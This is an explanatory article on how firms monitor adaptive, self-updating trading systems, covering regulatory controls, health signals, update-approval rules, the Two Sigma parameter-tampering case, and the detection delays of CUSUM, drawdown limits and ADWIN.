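# Automated risk monitors for adaptive trading systems, and how they fail

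## Adaptive trading systems and the controls around them

An adaptive trading system, or learner, is a program that buys and sells financial instruments and changes its own trading rules or parameters as new market data arrive. It may send thousands of orders a day, too many for a person to read before they go out. Firms therefore add a second layer of software, the monitor, which checks whether the learner is still working properly and can restrict or stop it.

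An ordinary trading program follows the rules it had in testing, faults included, until someone edits the code. An adaptive system changes as it learns, so the version running in June may behave quite differently from the one the firm tested in January, without anyone deciding that it should. The monitor is there to catch harmful changes, but it can miss them, especially when it depends on the same data or assumptions as the adaptive system, so that one condition defeats both (a shared blind spot). The best-documented accidents in automated trading involved software that did not learn, so some of the reasoning about monitors for adaptive systems relies on analogy, which does not always hold.

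### One order, from data to exchange

Suppose that a firm's learner trades a listed share and is about to buy 40,000 of them. The stages below follow the first case study in FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), which describes a hypothetical currency dealer. (FMSB is the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body that publishes standards of practice for wholesale markets.)

The system first takes in prices, the quantities on offer, the firm's own positions and sometimes news text. Forecasting models use these data to estimate, for example, that a share will rise slightly over the next ten minutes. Other models estimate how far the firm's own buying will push the price up, and how the new position would fit with the risk the firm is willing to carry. The decision stage weighs the expected gain against the cost and produces an order for 40,000 shares. An execution algorithm then splits this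 "parent order" into "child orders", perhaps eighty of 500 shares each, and an order router picks a trading venue for each one.

A firm checks each child order against pre-trade limits before the order leaves the firm. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, lists five limits that EU firms must have. A price collar rejects orders priced too far from the market. Three caps limit the value of an order, its volume, and the number of messages the firm may send. A throttle stops a strategy that has executed the same step too many times. Traders cannot override these hard blocks. Firms may also add soft blocks, which only warn.

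A cap on each child order is not enough by itself. If a fault sends the execution algorithm into a loop, it can buy 500 shares hundreds of times, and every order will pass a cap of 1,000 shares. So ESMA expects firms to check the parent order, each child order, and the running total of the child orders against the parent.

A firm that is not a member of the exchange sends its orders through a broker, which applies its own limits. These must be separate from the client's, and only the broker may set or change them, however good the client's controls are. The exchange also has checks, and it can halt trading when prices move too far too fast. ESMA does not allow a firm to rely on the exchange's checks alone.

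The real-time monitor runs alongside this path and takes readings from it. It can act on far more than a single order, and its broadest intervention is the kill function, which immediately cancels all of the firm's unexecuted orders and stops new ones.

| Control | What it goes by | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits | Price, size and number of the orders about to leave | The offending order |
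| Broker's limits | The client's orders, set against its credit and risk limits | The client's orders |
| Exchange's trading halt | Price moves in one instrument or across the market | Everyone's trading in that instrument or market |
| Real-time monitor | Orders, executions, positions, alerts from the pre-trade limits and, if the firm supplies them, the learner's forecasts | Anything from one algorithm in one market to all of the firm's algorithmic trading |
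| Kill function | A command from a person or from the monitor | Every unexecuted order and every new one |

Only the monitor checks whether the learner's forecasts are still worth acting on. A learner whose forecasts no longer bear any relation to prices can keep buying 40,000 shares at a time, at sensible prices and within every limit, and lose money all day. FMSB puts great weight on the limits at the gate because they cap the exposure that a bad model can build up. They do cap it, but the firm cannot learn from them that the model is bad. FMSB concedes part of this when it calls for additional "detective" controls to pick up unexpected outcomes in time where the gate does not bound a model's behaviour well enough.

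### What makes a system adaptive

A trading system is adaptive if its behaviour keeps changing with data after it starts trading, which can happen in several ways. Using machine learning does not by itself make a system adaptive. A neural network that a firm trained last year and has not changed since is, for a monitor's purposes, an ordinary program with an unusually opaque rule.

The mildest form of adaptation is periodic retraining. A firm might refit its price-forecasting model every month on the latest two years of data and freeze it until the next refit. The model changes on known dates, so people can test each new version before it trades. ESMA says a firm should consider retesting after it retrains a machine-learning component.

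With online learning there are no such dates. The model adjusts after every observation, typically by a rule of this kind:

new weight = old weight + η × (outcome − forecast) × input

Here η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets how strongly one error moves the model. In FMSB's currency-dealer case, the price, risk and market-impact models all update on live data. Each update is too small to merit attention, but a weight that grows by 0.2% each trading day is about 65% larger after 250 days, without anyone having approved a change. ESMA warns firms that small recalibrations can add up to a material change in a model's output that nobody has tested.

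In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that earned more. FMSB's currency dealer uses it to optimise order execution and adjust the prices it shows to clients. In a second FMSB case, also hypothetical, two dealers each run reinforcement-learning agents that make markets in corporate bonds. These agents reset spreads, order sizes and quotes based on their own results, with little human input. Such an agent generates part of its own training data because its orders move the prices it learns from. FMSB describes how it might mistake a price rise caused by its own buying for a signal to buy more.

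A language-model agent can adapt without changes to the model's weights. *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research systems of this type. FinMem stores market events and trading outcomes in a layered memory and adjusts its risk tolerance as conditions change. ATLAS rewrites its central agent's instructions in response to market feedback. A firm that only compares model files over time would therefore miss this kind of adaptation.

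### What separates the monitor from older checks

The people in the risk department decide how much the firm may lose, help set the limits, and answer for the result. The monitor applies their decisions continuously, without needing any of them to be watching. EU rules also require human monitoring in real time, by both the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk function. ESMA does not consider the head of the trading desk independent, nor an IT department without the authority to challenge a trader.

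Validators examine and test a model, then agree on an approved range, the set of behaviours within which the firm will let it operate. Their approval applies to the model as it stood that day. If the model updates itself daily, the version trading six months later is no longer the one they approved, and a person or an automated system has to keep checking whether it still falls within the approved range.

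A stop-loss is an instruction inside the strategy, for instance to sell if a position has lost 2%. It runs in the same program as the rest of the strategy and uses the same prices and record of positions, so if that record is wrong, the stop-loss will fire at the wrong moment or never. It also acts only after the loss has occurred. A monitor outside the strategy can keep its own record and act on earlier signs, such as growing forecast errors or a burst of cancelled orders.

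A risk monitor does not need to use AI. According to FMSB, the control layers around trading models today do not rely on AI, and it does not expect AI systems to take over supervision in the near term. If so, most monitors are collections of thresholds and statistical tests that people chose.

### The rules behind the controls

The central EU text is RTS 6, a 2017 Commission regulation for investment firms that trade by algorithm. It requires them to apply pre-trade controls to every algorithmic order, monitor their algorithmic trading in real time, keep a kill function ready, and assess and validate their systems once a year. The nearest American counterpart is SEC Rule 15c3-5, the "market access rule". It requires broker-dealers with access to an exchange to keep credit limits and checks against erroneous orders under their own control, for their clients' orders as well as their own. ESMA's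 briefing, published on 26 February 2026, has less legal force than either. ESMA (2026) describes it as a "nonbinding convergence tool", meant to bring national supervisors' practices closer together. A firm does not break the law merely by departing from the briefing, but its supervisor may well be using it as a checklist.

RTS 6 does not address AI specifically. The EU's AI Act does, but it reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" uses, and ESMA wrote that these did not include AI-based algorithmic trading as of February 2026. Marketing copy that presents a trading algorithm as high-risk under the Act is therefore wrong on ESMA's reading. The list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year. Lighter transparency duties can apply where a system deals directly with people.

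Experts disagree about whether the existing rules are adequate for trading systems that learn. In *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective* (2022), Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl argued that the existing safeguards had become obsolete. FMSB sees no clear need at present for separate rules on AI, because model governance and pre-trade limits apply whatever the technique. This is reassuring only if the limits work. ESMA examined pre-trade controls with national supervisors in 2024 and found that most firms had them, but that implementation and governance often diverged and were not always robust.

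### How far autonomous trading has gone

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 52% of the financial firms surveyed were adopting "agentic" AI, meaning roughly AI that carries out chains of actions by itself. That figure covers every use in a finance company, including customer service and software development. It combines the 29% of firms running pilots with the 23% that were further along, and Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) describes the whole 52% as "experimenting". In "trading and portfolio intelligence", about 40% of the fintechs and 42% of the traditional institutions that answered reported AI of any kind, again including pilots. Neither figure shows how many firms use systems that trade by themselves.

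Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told central bankers in her June speech *Agents of change* that trading firms for now mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Her footnote points to the FMSB review, so the two sources are one piece of evidence. The review draws on discussions with practitioners at FMSB's member firms and includes no counts. Those firms have some interest in concluding that their present controls are adequate, but they are also well placed to know how they use AI. They report that AI most often supplies inputs, such as price forecasts and liquidity measures, to larger systems, and that no market-facing system runs without human supervision.

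In the same month, ESMA wrote that some market participants generate trading signals with reinforcement learning, deep learning or generative AI, and that conventional algorithms turn those signals into orders, "often directly with no human intervention". FMSB, by contrast, understands that nobody uses generative AI in direct trading applications. Much of this disagreement is probably about terms. In FMSB's own currency-dealer case, a language model converts news into a sentiment signal several steps before any order, which fits ESMA's description but is not "direct" use in FMSB's sense. "Autonomous" can also mean different things. If a trader watches a screen while a system sends thousands of orders that nobody approved one by one, FMSB will correctly call the system supervised, but it is still autonomous enough to need a monitor.

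FMSB gives an example of reinforcement learning in order execution but names no firm. ESMA mentions the technique only for signals and gives no numbers. It is reasonable to believe that some firms use it for execution, but these sources are not enough to estimate how many.

Language-model agents that trade by themselves are further from routine use. Hua and colleagues found that most of the evidence on how such agents execute orders comes from backtests, replays of historical data or dry runs. The retail trader at the centre of the Los Angeles Times article *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (2026) ran his agent on a simulated account of $100,000. In November 2026, the professional traders in St. Clair's *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* gave the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships as reasons for the delay,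 though they are not neutral judges because their own jobs are in question.

AI models have done poorly in public trading contests. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* describes Alpha Arena, where eight leading models traded US technology stocks in four two-week competitions, with $10,000 per model in each. Together they lost about a third of the capital, and only six of the 32 results showed a profit. Two-week contests are weak evidence of skill, and the trade counts may matter more to anyone designing a monitor. Under the same prompt, one model placed 158 trades and another 1,418. A firm that replaces one model with another without changing the instructions cannot assume that its old estimate of a normal day's trading still applies.

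## What it means for a learner to be healthy

A learner is healthy when it works as intended within its approved range. It works as intended if its forecasts still relate to later prices in roughly the way validators measured, and if it still turns those forecasts into orders the way its designers planned. The approved range limits what the learner may do with a forecast, such as which instruments it may trade and how large a position it may take.

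American bank supervisors use a similar test. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced guidance from 2011, describes ongoing monitoring as an evaluation of how far a model is "performing as expected" as markets, products and clients change. The guidance is not binding, and it excludes generative and agentic AI, so it does not cover language-model trading agents. Still, applying this test to any learner requires someone to write down what to expect before it starts trading. Otherwise, nobody will be able to tell later whether a bad week was a malfunction.

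### What health is not

A learner's health is different from its profitability. If a strategy earns 12% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 12%, and its monthly returns are independent and normally distributed, those returns average 1% with a standard deviation of about 3.5%. The strategy will then lose money in about 39% of months even when nothing is wrong with it. If a fault doubles every position in a month when the forecasts happen to be good, the learner earns twice what it should even though it is broken. A monitor that reacts only to losses will miss the fault until the first bad month, when the fault doubles the loss.

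A healthy learner can also break the rules. Suppose that on a Sunday evening a regulator bans short selling in bank shares, and nobody narrows the learner's approved range overnight. A learner that sold bank shares short last week, as its designers intended, does so again on Monday morning. It is now breaking the law, though nothing in it has changed. Conversely, as noted earlier, a learner with worthless forecasts can stay within every limit.

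A healthy learner can also harm the market. Many strategies cut their positions when prices become more volatile. In a falling market with few buyers, a learner that does this as planned will push prices down further. Other people bear much of the cost, so the learner's own profit figures may not show it. A badly broken learner that trades small amounts of a heavily traded share may hurt only its owner.

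A firm should keep these questions separate because the problems behind them need different fixes. For example, retraining may correct bad forecasts, but it cannot lift a ban on short selling.

### Four families of health signals

A monitor can measure a learner's input data, the model itself, the orders it sends, and the results, but no single measurement establishes that the learner is healthy.

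The inputs give the earliest warning, because the monitor can compare new data with the training data before the learner has traded on them. One common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The firm sorts the values of an input into bins, then compares the share of recent values in each bin, p, with the share of training values, q, and adds up over the bins:

PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q)

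The population stability index is zero when market conditions occur as often as they did in the training data, and it grows as the frequencies diverge. For example, if the gap between a stock's best buying and selling prices was narrow 60% of the time in the training data, medium 30% and wide 10%, and this week's figures are 30%, 40% and 30%, the index is 0.46. Credit-risk modellers conventionally treat anything above 0.25 as a large shift. The learner is now trading more often with wide gaps, which made up only a small part of its training.

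A large distance does not prove that the forecasts have become worse, and they can become worse while the distance stays near zero. Suppose good company news used to raise a share's price for an hour, and now raises it for only a minute because competitors react faster. The news arrives as often as before and in the same words, so the inputs look normal, but the learner buys too late every time. Retraining on recent data can also keep the distance small, because the training set moves with the market. This week's data will always resemble the training set, however far both have moved from the data that the validators used.

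The second family of signals measures the model, most directly through forecast calibration. If a model has forecast a 60% chance of a rise on 1,000 occasions, the price should have risen on about 600 of them. Chance alone typically moves that count by 15 or so, so a count of 540 would be strong evidence that the forecasts have become overconfident, though weaker if they overlapped in time, as they often do. Calibration detects the case of the fast-fading news, but the monitor has to wait for the outcomes, which takes ten minutes for a ten-minute forecast and three months for a three-month one. A model can also be well calibrated but useless, as when it always forecasts a 50% chance of a rise for a share that rises on half of all days.

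Parameter change needs no outcomes. After each update the monitor can compute how far the learner's parameters, θ, have moved from their approved values, relative to the size of those values:

parameter change = ‖θ now − θ approved‖ / ‖θ approved‖

This catches a corrupted update before the new version sends any orders. But it is a crude measure, because very different weights in a neural network can produce almost the same forecasts, while a small change in one sensitive weight can alter them a lot. Running both versions on a fixed set of test inputs and comparing their forecasts gives a better idea of what has changed.

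Some learners average the forecasts of several models, called an ensemble, and disagreement among the models is also a signal of the learner's health. Suppose five models forecast a share's return over the next ten minutes, in hundredths of a percent. On an ordinary day they give 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2. On an unfamiliar day they give −6, 4, 9, 1 and 4. The average is 2.4 both times, so the learner would place the same order, but the standard deviation has risen from 0.5 to 4.9. This disagreement appears as soon as the data become unfamiliar, but not when all five models make the same mistake, which is likely if they learned from the same data.

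Faults between the forecast and the order tend to appear first in the learner's behaviour. An execution algorithm stuck in a loop may go from ten orders a minute to several hundred within seconds, well before the profit figures mean anything. Turnover, the value traded in a day divided by the average value of the portfolio, responds more slowly but filters out harmless bursts. For concentration, the monitor can square each position's share of the portfolio, w, and add up the squares:

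H = Σ w²

Fifty equal positions give an H of 0.02. If one of them grows to 30% of the portfolio and the other 49 share the rest equally, H rises to 0.10, the same as for ten equal positions. The pre-trade limits supply another behavioural signal. ESMA wants repeated soft blocks to alert the staff who monitor trading in real time, so they can check for unusual activity. Behavioural signals miss a learner that trades on worthless forecasts at its usual pace and in its usual sizes.

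Outcomes cover everything that costs money, including causes that nobody thought to measure. Besides profit, the usual measure is drawdown, the fall from the highest value reached so far:

drawdown = 1 − (current value / highest value so far)

A portfolio that grows from 100 to 120 and then drops to 102 is still in profit but has a 15% drawdown. Profit and drawdown are both slow and noisy measures, as the 39% of losing months suggests, and both miss faults that happen to make money.

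Execution cost is a quicker measure, because every order provides a reading. Suppose the learner decides to buy 40,000 shares when the price is €25.00, forecasts that its own buying will cost it 0.06%, or €600, and ends up paying €25.04 on average. The actual cost is 0.16%, or €1,600. One such order proves little, since the price may have risen for other reasons. A gap of that size averaged over several hundred orders is good evidence that the learner's estimate of its market impact is out of date. Execution cost does not show whether the learner's price forecasts are still good.

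Reading the signals together helps to locate a fault. If the input distances jump and the order rate doubles on the morning of a central-bank decision, but calibration stays steady, the learner is probably handling an unusual day. If the inputs look ordinary but calibration gets worse week after week, the relation between the inputs and prices has probably changed. How far a signal must move to trigger an alarm, and how long that takes, is a separate statistical problem.

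### Telling learning from malfunction

Each of these signals measures a difference from a baseline, whether that is the training data, the approved parameters, a normal day's turnover or the forecast cost. The baseline for an ordinary program is easy to choose, because the program that was tested is the one that should be running. When a model's performance is persistently outside its thresholds, the Federal Reserve suggests adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping the model. But a learner recalibrates itself all the time, and that recalibration may be the cause of the problem.

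If the monitor raises an alarm at any departure from the version that validators approved in January, it will flag all learning, and the firm would do as well with a program that does not learn. The obvious alternative is to compare each new version with the one before it and reject large changes.

Suppose one parameter sets the size of the learner's positions, and the monitor accepts any update that raises it by no more than 2%. The learner updates once each trading day and uses the full allowance every time. After 50 updates, or ten weeks, the parameter is 1.02⁵⁰, or about 2.7, times its approved value. A position that would have been €1 million is now €2.7 million, and the monitor has raised no alarms.

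To close this gap, the monitor must compare every update with the last approved version as well as with the previous one. If the parameter may be at most 25% above its approved value, the monitor will reject the twelfth update. The monitor still needs the comparison with the previous version to catch a jump of 20% in one night. Such a jump would stay within the 25% limit, but a bug or a bad batch of data probably caused it, since one ordinary day of data should not.

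ESMA's warning that small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change describes this case. ESMA defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance posture, and says that firms must timestamp, approve and record each one. The definition sets no numerical threshold, so each firm has to decide when a series of immaterial updates amounts to a material change.

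Medical regulators face the same problem with diagnostic software that keeps learning after they approve it. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated several automatic rules for accepting updates. They scored each version on sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). A new version passed if it was better on at least one score and no more than five percentage points worse on the other. The rules differed in which earlier versions the new one was compared with.

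In one simulation, every candidate was 2.5 points worse than the current version on one score and 1.25 points better on the other, and the score that got worse alternated between candidates. After two steps the software is 1.25 points worse on both scores, even though each step looks like a fair trade. In another simulation, the candidates improved for fifteen rounds and then alternately declined and recovered. The table gives the average sensitivity at the end of each simulation.

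| Rule for accepting an update | Steadily worsening candidates | Candidates that improve, then fluctuate |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 79% | 70% |
| Compare with the version in use | 72% | 80% |
| Compare with the first version | 78% | 75% |
| Compare with every version accepted so far | 78% | 80% |

Comparing each update with the version in use let quality decline gradually in the first simulation, much as the 2% rule does. Comparing with the first version prevented that, but it did badly in the second simulation, where the first version was weak. Once the software had improved to about 80%, the rule accepted almost any decline because the software was still better than the first version. A trading firm's validators therefore have to replace the approved version when the learner has really improved. Otherwise the learner can lose all its gains since January and still pass. Comparing with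 every accepted version worked in both simulations, although Feng and colleagues found that rules of this kind cannot control errors indefinitely without holding back good updates. They suggest that human experts do a full review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to the automatic rule.

These results assume that the patient population stays the same, but markets change. When Feng and colleagues let the ranking of the versions change over time, bad updates looked good at particular moments, and the rule that had worked in both simulations approved them. The rule ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for never updating. Averaged over the whole run, the gap was much smaller, at 69% against 71%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that such procedures control their error rate only if the data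 follow one unchanging distribution over the entire period. A trading firm therefore cannot assume that the guarantee of a rule taken from medicine will hold in its markets.

A monitor can run a frozen copy of the learner's last approved version on the same live data, without letting the copy trade. This is the most useful reference available for a learner, because a change in the market affects both versions. The Federal Reserve mentions benchmarking against other models as one way to assess a model's soundness. If both versions get worse by a similar amount, the market has probably changed, or the data they share are faulty. If only the learner's forecasts get worse, it has learned something harmful. If the learner does better than the copy in both calm and volatile months, there is good reason to think it is learning. The comparison takes time, because the learner can do better for a week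 by chance. It also doesn't measure execution costs, because the copy never sends an order.

### Two Sigma: fourteen models changed after approval

Two Sigma, a New York investment manager, trades on the forecasts of many quantitative models. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the firm kept model parameters in a database that its modellers could edit without review. From November 2021 to August 2023 one modeller altered 14 live models. The changes lost some clients about $165 million, which the firm repaid, and gave others more than $400 million in unintended gains. Two Sigma paid a $90 million penalty.

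Although a person rather than a learner made these changes, they are still a good test of the argument, because the firm was trading on different parameters from those approved in validation.

The SEC sued the modeller in September 2025. In *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), the SEC alleges that he told the firm his models produced unique forecasts when his changes had made them replicate the forecasts of other Two Sigma models. Prosecutors brought criminal charges on the same day. In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that he also tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform, and that the firm paid him about $23 million for one year based on the results. It also alleges that he altered the parameters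 again to hide the tampering after the firm discovered it. Prosecutors described him as a fugitive at the time. In a court filing quoted in Bloomberg's *Ex Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025), he called the "inadequacy of Two Sigma's controls" a sign of wider dysfunction, which he attributed to a dispute between the firm's two founders.

Some of the four families of signals would have worked much better than others here. Input distances would not have risen, because nothing was wrong with the market data. Total profit would have been misleading, because gains of more than $400 million against losses of $165 million left the clients as a group at least $235 million ahead. Behaviour might have revealed the changes, since the SEC alleges that they caused the firm to trade in "amounts, concentrations, and frequencies" that differed from its intended strategies. A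 monitor could have distinguished these differences from ordinary variation only if they were large enough, and the SEC gives no figures for their size.

When models start copying one another, their forecasts converge and disagreement among them falls. A monitor that treats only high disagreement as a danger will then classify the learner as healthy. The monitor should also raise an alarm when disagreement falls without explanation.

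The simplest check, a nightly comparison of the live parameters with the approved ones, would have worked best and exposed the first edit within a day. A comparison with the previous night's parameters would have flagged each edit once and then treated it as normal, so an alert that nobody followed up on Tuesday would have been gone by Wednesday. Either way, the firm would have needed to keep the approved values where the modeller could not change them. The allegation about misleading test data points to another weakness. If the tests behind an approval are wrong, a monitor can confirm that the model has not changed since, but its record of how the model should perform is wrong from the start.

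With a learner, the nightly comparison would find differences every night, so the firm would have to fall back on limiting how far the parameters may move. But a learner's updates follow from its data and its learning rule, so a firm that logs both, along with any random numbers the rule uses, can repeat last night's update on a separate machine and check that it produces the same parameters. If it does not, something other than learning has changed them. A match rules out an edit like the ones at Two Sigma, but the firm still needs the frozen copy to tell whether the learning was any good.

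## How quickly a failing learner can be detected

Every health signal fluctuates even when the learner is fine, so the monitor needs a threshold. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) describes how a lower threshold catches a failure sooner but raises more false alarms. This tradeoff is worse when the failure is small compared with the ordinary noise in the signal, and in daily profit the noise is many times larger than the failure.

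### The CUSUM chart

The standard tool for detecting a small but lasting change is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. A monitor can apply it to daily returns.

1. Divide each day's return by the standard deviation of daily returns. Call the result x.
2. Choose a reference value k halfway between the average x of a healthy strategy and the average x of a failed one.
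3. Update a running sum each day: S today = max(0, S yesterday + k − x).
4. Raise an alarm when S reaches a threshold h, then reset S to zero.

While the strategy is healthy, x exceeds k on average and the sum keeps falling back to zero. After a failure, the sum tends to climb. Because the sum cannot fall below zero, later losses don't have to offset the gains of a good year before the alarm can sound.

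The average run length (ARL) is the mean number of readings before an alarm. For a healthy strategy it is the mean time to a false alarm and should be long. For a failed one it is the mean detection delay and should be short. David Siegmund's approximation, from 1985, gives both:

ARL ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²), where b = h + 1.166

Here Δ is the average daily change in the sum, ignoring the floor. It is negative for a healthy strategy and positive for a failed one. The 1.166 corrects for the sum usually jumping a little past the threshold. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses the formula mainly because it is simple, but *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) calls it "fairly accurate" for small changes, the case that matters here.

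### A strategy that stops working

The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return above the interest on cash, divided by the standard deviation of its returns, usually over a year. The strategy from the previous section has a Sharpe ratio of 1 if its 12% annual return is measured above cash, since its standard deviation is also 12%.

Suppose this ratio falls to 0 overnight, daily returns are independent and normal with a constant standard deviation, and the firm will accept one false alarm in ten years, or 2,520 trading days. With 252 trading days in a year, the average daily x is 1/√252, or 0.063, before the failure and 0 after it. So k is 0.0315, and Δ is −0.0315 before the failure and +0.0315 after it. In both cases 1/(2Δ²) is 504.

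Write y for 2 × 0.0315 × b. The false-alarm target then fixes y:

504 × (e^y − y − 1) = 2,520, so e^y − y − 1 = 5 and y ≈ 2.091

This makes b about 33.2 and the threshold h about 32 daily standard deviations, a cumulative shortfall of about 24% of capital. The mean delay follows from the same y:

504 × (e^(−y) + y − 1) = 504 × 1.214 ≈ 612 trading days

That is 2.4 years. For a fall from 3 to 0, the daily change is three times as large, so 504 becomes 56, y becomes 3.910, and the delay is 56 × 2.930, or about 164 days. Both figures assume the worst case for the chart, in which the sum is zero when the failure begins.

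The firm can shorten the delay by accepting more false alarms:

| Fall in annual Sharpe ratio | Mean delay at one false alarm a year | Mean delay at one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0 | 142 days | 612 days |
| 2 to 0 | 92 days | 281 days |
| 3 to 0 | 64 days | 164 days |

That chart raises an alarm after 142 days on average if the strategy has stopped working, but it also raises a false alarm after 252 days on average if the strategy still works. An alarm is therefore only weak evidence that anything is wrong.

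Partial failures take even longer to detect. If the ratio falls from 1 to 0.5, the chart with one false alarm in ten years takes about 1,100 days to detect the drop. These calculations also assume that the healthy ratio is known and fixed. If a learner's ratio rises from 1 to 2 and the firm leaves the chart tuned to 1, the learner can lose the whole gain and still be classed as healthy.

Even so, CUSUM is a large improvement on older practice in fund management. Yashchin, a statistician at IBM, and his co-authors showed that it can detect in 40 months that a fund is merely matching its benchmark. People often say it takes 40 years to tell whether a fund beats its benchmark.

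### When returns are neither normal nor independent

Real returns have fat tails, meaning extreme days are more common than the normal distribution implies. On the chart for a Sharpe ratio of 1, a loss of ten standard deviations moves the sum only about a third of the way to its threshold, and such shocks largely average out over hundreds of days. Fat tails matter more on a chart designed for quick detection, which might have a threshold of 4 or 5, because a single bad day is enough to trigger an alarm.

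Volatility also tends to stay high or low for a while. If it stays 50% above the figure in step 1 while the average return is unchanged, the chart raises a false alarm roughly every three years instead of every ten. Dividing by a recent estimate of volatility reduces these false alarms, but it also partly masks the change when a learner starts to take too much risk.

Positive serial correlation means that bad days tend to follow bad days, as can happen when a strategy holds assets with stale prices. Losses then bunch together and resemble a failure. If the correlation is 0.2 between consecutive days and decays geometrically at longer lags, the same threshold gives a false alarm about every five years. If the firm raises the threshold to return to one false alarm every ten years, the mean detection delay grows from 612 to about 740 days.

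### Drawdown limits

Many people would use a simpler rule and stop the strategy once its drawdown, the fall from its peak, is too large. In *You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?*, Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2017) calculated how deep and how long drawdowns are likely to be if returns are independent and normal. After ten years of trading, a healthy strategy has a 5% chance of being in a drawdown deeper than about 1.5 times its annual standard deviation divided by its Sharpe ratio. For the 12% strategy, that is 18%. The same strategy has a 5% chance of being in a drawdown that has lasted more than about two years. For a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, that threshold is seven years or more.

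Those percentages refer to a look on one chosen date, whereas a monitor looks every day. If gains and losses add up without compounding, the drawdown obeys its own version of step 3:

drawdown today = max(0, drawdown yesterday − return today)

A drawdown limit is a CUSUM with the reference value set to zero, so Siegmund's formula applies to it. A healthy strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 reaches the 18% limit about once every ten years on average, so its chance of reaching it within a ten-year run is around 60%, not 5%.

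After the Sharpe ratio falls from 1 to 0, this limit takes about 640 days to trigger, only slightly longer than the proper chart's 612. Drawdown limits become crude if a firm gives every strategy with 12% volatility the same round limit of 10%. A healthy strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 3 will then hit the limit about once every twelve years, and a healthy one with a ratio of 1 will hit it about every 20 months.

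Bailey and López de Prado, in *Stop-outs under serial correlation and the triple penance rule*, ask how long a firm should wait for a losing manager to recover. Their starting point is the result that only 5% of healthy strategies would fall below after t years. With a yearly mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, it is:

μt − 1.645 × σ × √t

At first the second term grows faster, so this line falls. It reaches its lowest point at t = (1.645σ/2μ)² and returns to zero after four times as long. The recovery therefore takes three times as long as the fall, whatever the Sharpe ratio or the percentage chosen, a result called the "triple penance". For the 12% strategy, the line reaches its low, a loss of 8%, after about eight months and returns to zero after about 32 months.

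CAIA, an association for investment professionals, summarises the rule as saying that recovery from the maximum drawdown takes three times as long as the fall. That is slightly misleading, because the rule describes the 5% line, not the path of any one strategy. The 5% also applies to each date separately. About a quarter of healthy strategies will at some point be down by as much as the line's lowest value, so a firm that fires every manager who reaches the line will fire far more than 5% of its good ones.

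The rule assumes that returns are independent and follow one unchanging normal distribution with a positive mean. According to Bailey and López de Prado, firms that wrongly assume this dismiss up to three times as many skilled managers as they intended. The assumption of one unchanging distribution is doubtful for a learner.

### ADWIN

Unlike CUSUM, ADWIN (adaptive windowing) doesn't require someone to specify what a healthy learner and a failed one look like. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it for streams of readings, such as a 1 each time the learner forecasts the wrong direction and a 0 each time it is right.

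ADWIN keeps a window of recent readings. As readings arrive, it tries different ways of cutting the window into an older and a newer part, and compares their averages. If the averages differ by more than a cutoff ε, it reports a change and drops the older part. The window therefore grows while nothing happens and shrinks after a change. In the simplest version the cutoff is:

ε = √( ln(4n/α) / 2m ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

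The older part has n₀ readings, the newer part n₁, and the whole window n. The firm chooses α, which limits the chance of a false alarm.

Suppose ADWIN's window holds 50,000 ten-minute forecasts, 45% of them wrong, and the learner then loses its edge, so that half of its new forecasts are wrong. With α at 5%, ADWIN needs about 3,250 new forecasts to detect the change. A learner that forecasts one share, on an exchange open for eight and a half hours, makes 51 separate forecasts a day, so detection takes 64 trading days. With a hundred shares, it would take less than a day if the errors were independent. But shares move together, so one market-wide surprise can spoil a hundred forecasts at once. These correlated errors put the true delay somewhere in between, and they also mean that the cutoff no longer limits false alarms as intended.

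ADWIN has had mixed results in recent tests. In *What Changed?* (2026), it had a false-alarm rate of 0.18 at its default settings and missed 60% of the changes in SEA, a standard artificial data stream. When it did detect a change, the delay ranged from 56 to 5,320 readings. ADWIN is weakest when a change is slow, because no single point then separates a clearly good period from a clearly bad one. In the initial phase of *When to Retrain* (2026), ADWIN triggered no retraining in 27 configurations with gradual drift. The model updated itself after every observation, which kept its errors too stable for ADWIN to detect a change.

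### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

An ordinary 5% significance test is valid for one look at the data. A monitor that repeats it every day will eventually raise a false alarm by chance. *Propose, Don't Judge* (Qu, Chen and Wang, 2026) used ten years of Chinese share data to test investment factors, which are rules for ranking shares by expected return. Applying an ordinary test daily and accepting each factor the first time it passed admitted about 86 substandard factors per run of seven to ten years. A sequential procedure admitted about 12. Daily testing explains only part of this gap, because the sequential procedure also corrected for the number of factors being tested. A single test after 500 days, with a similar correction, admitted about 16.

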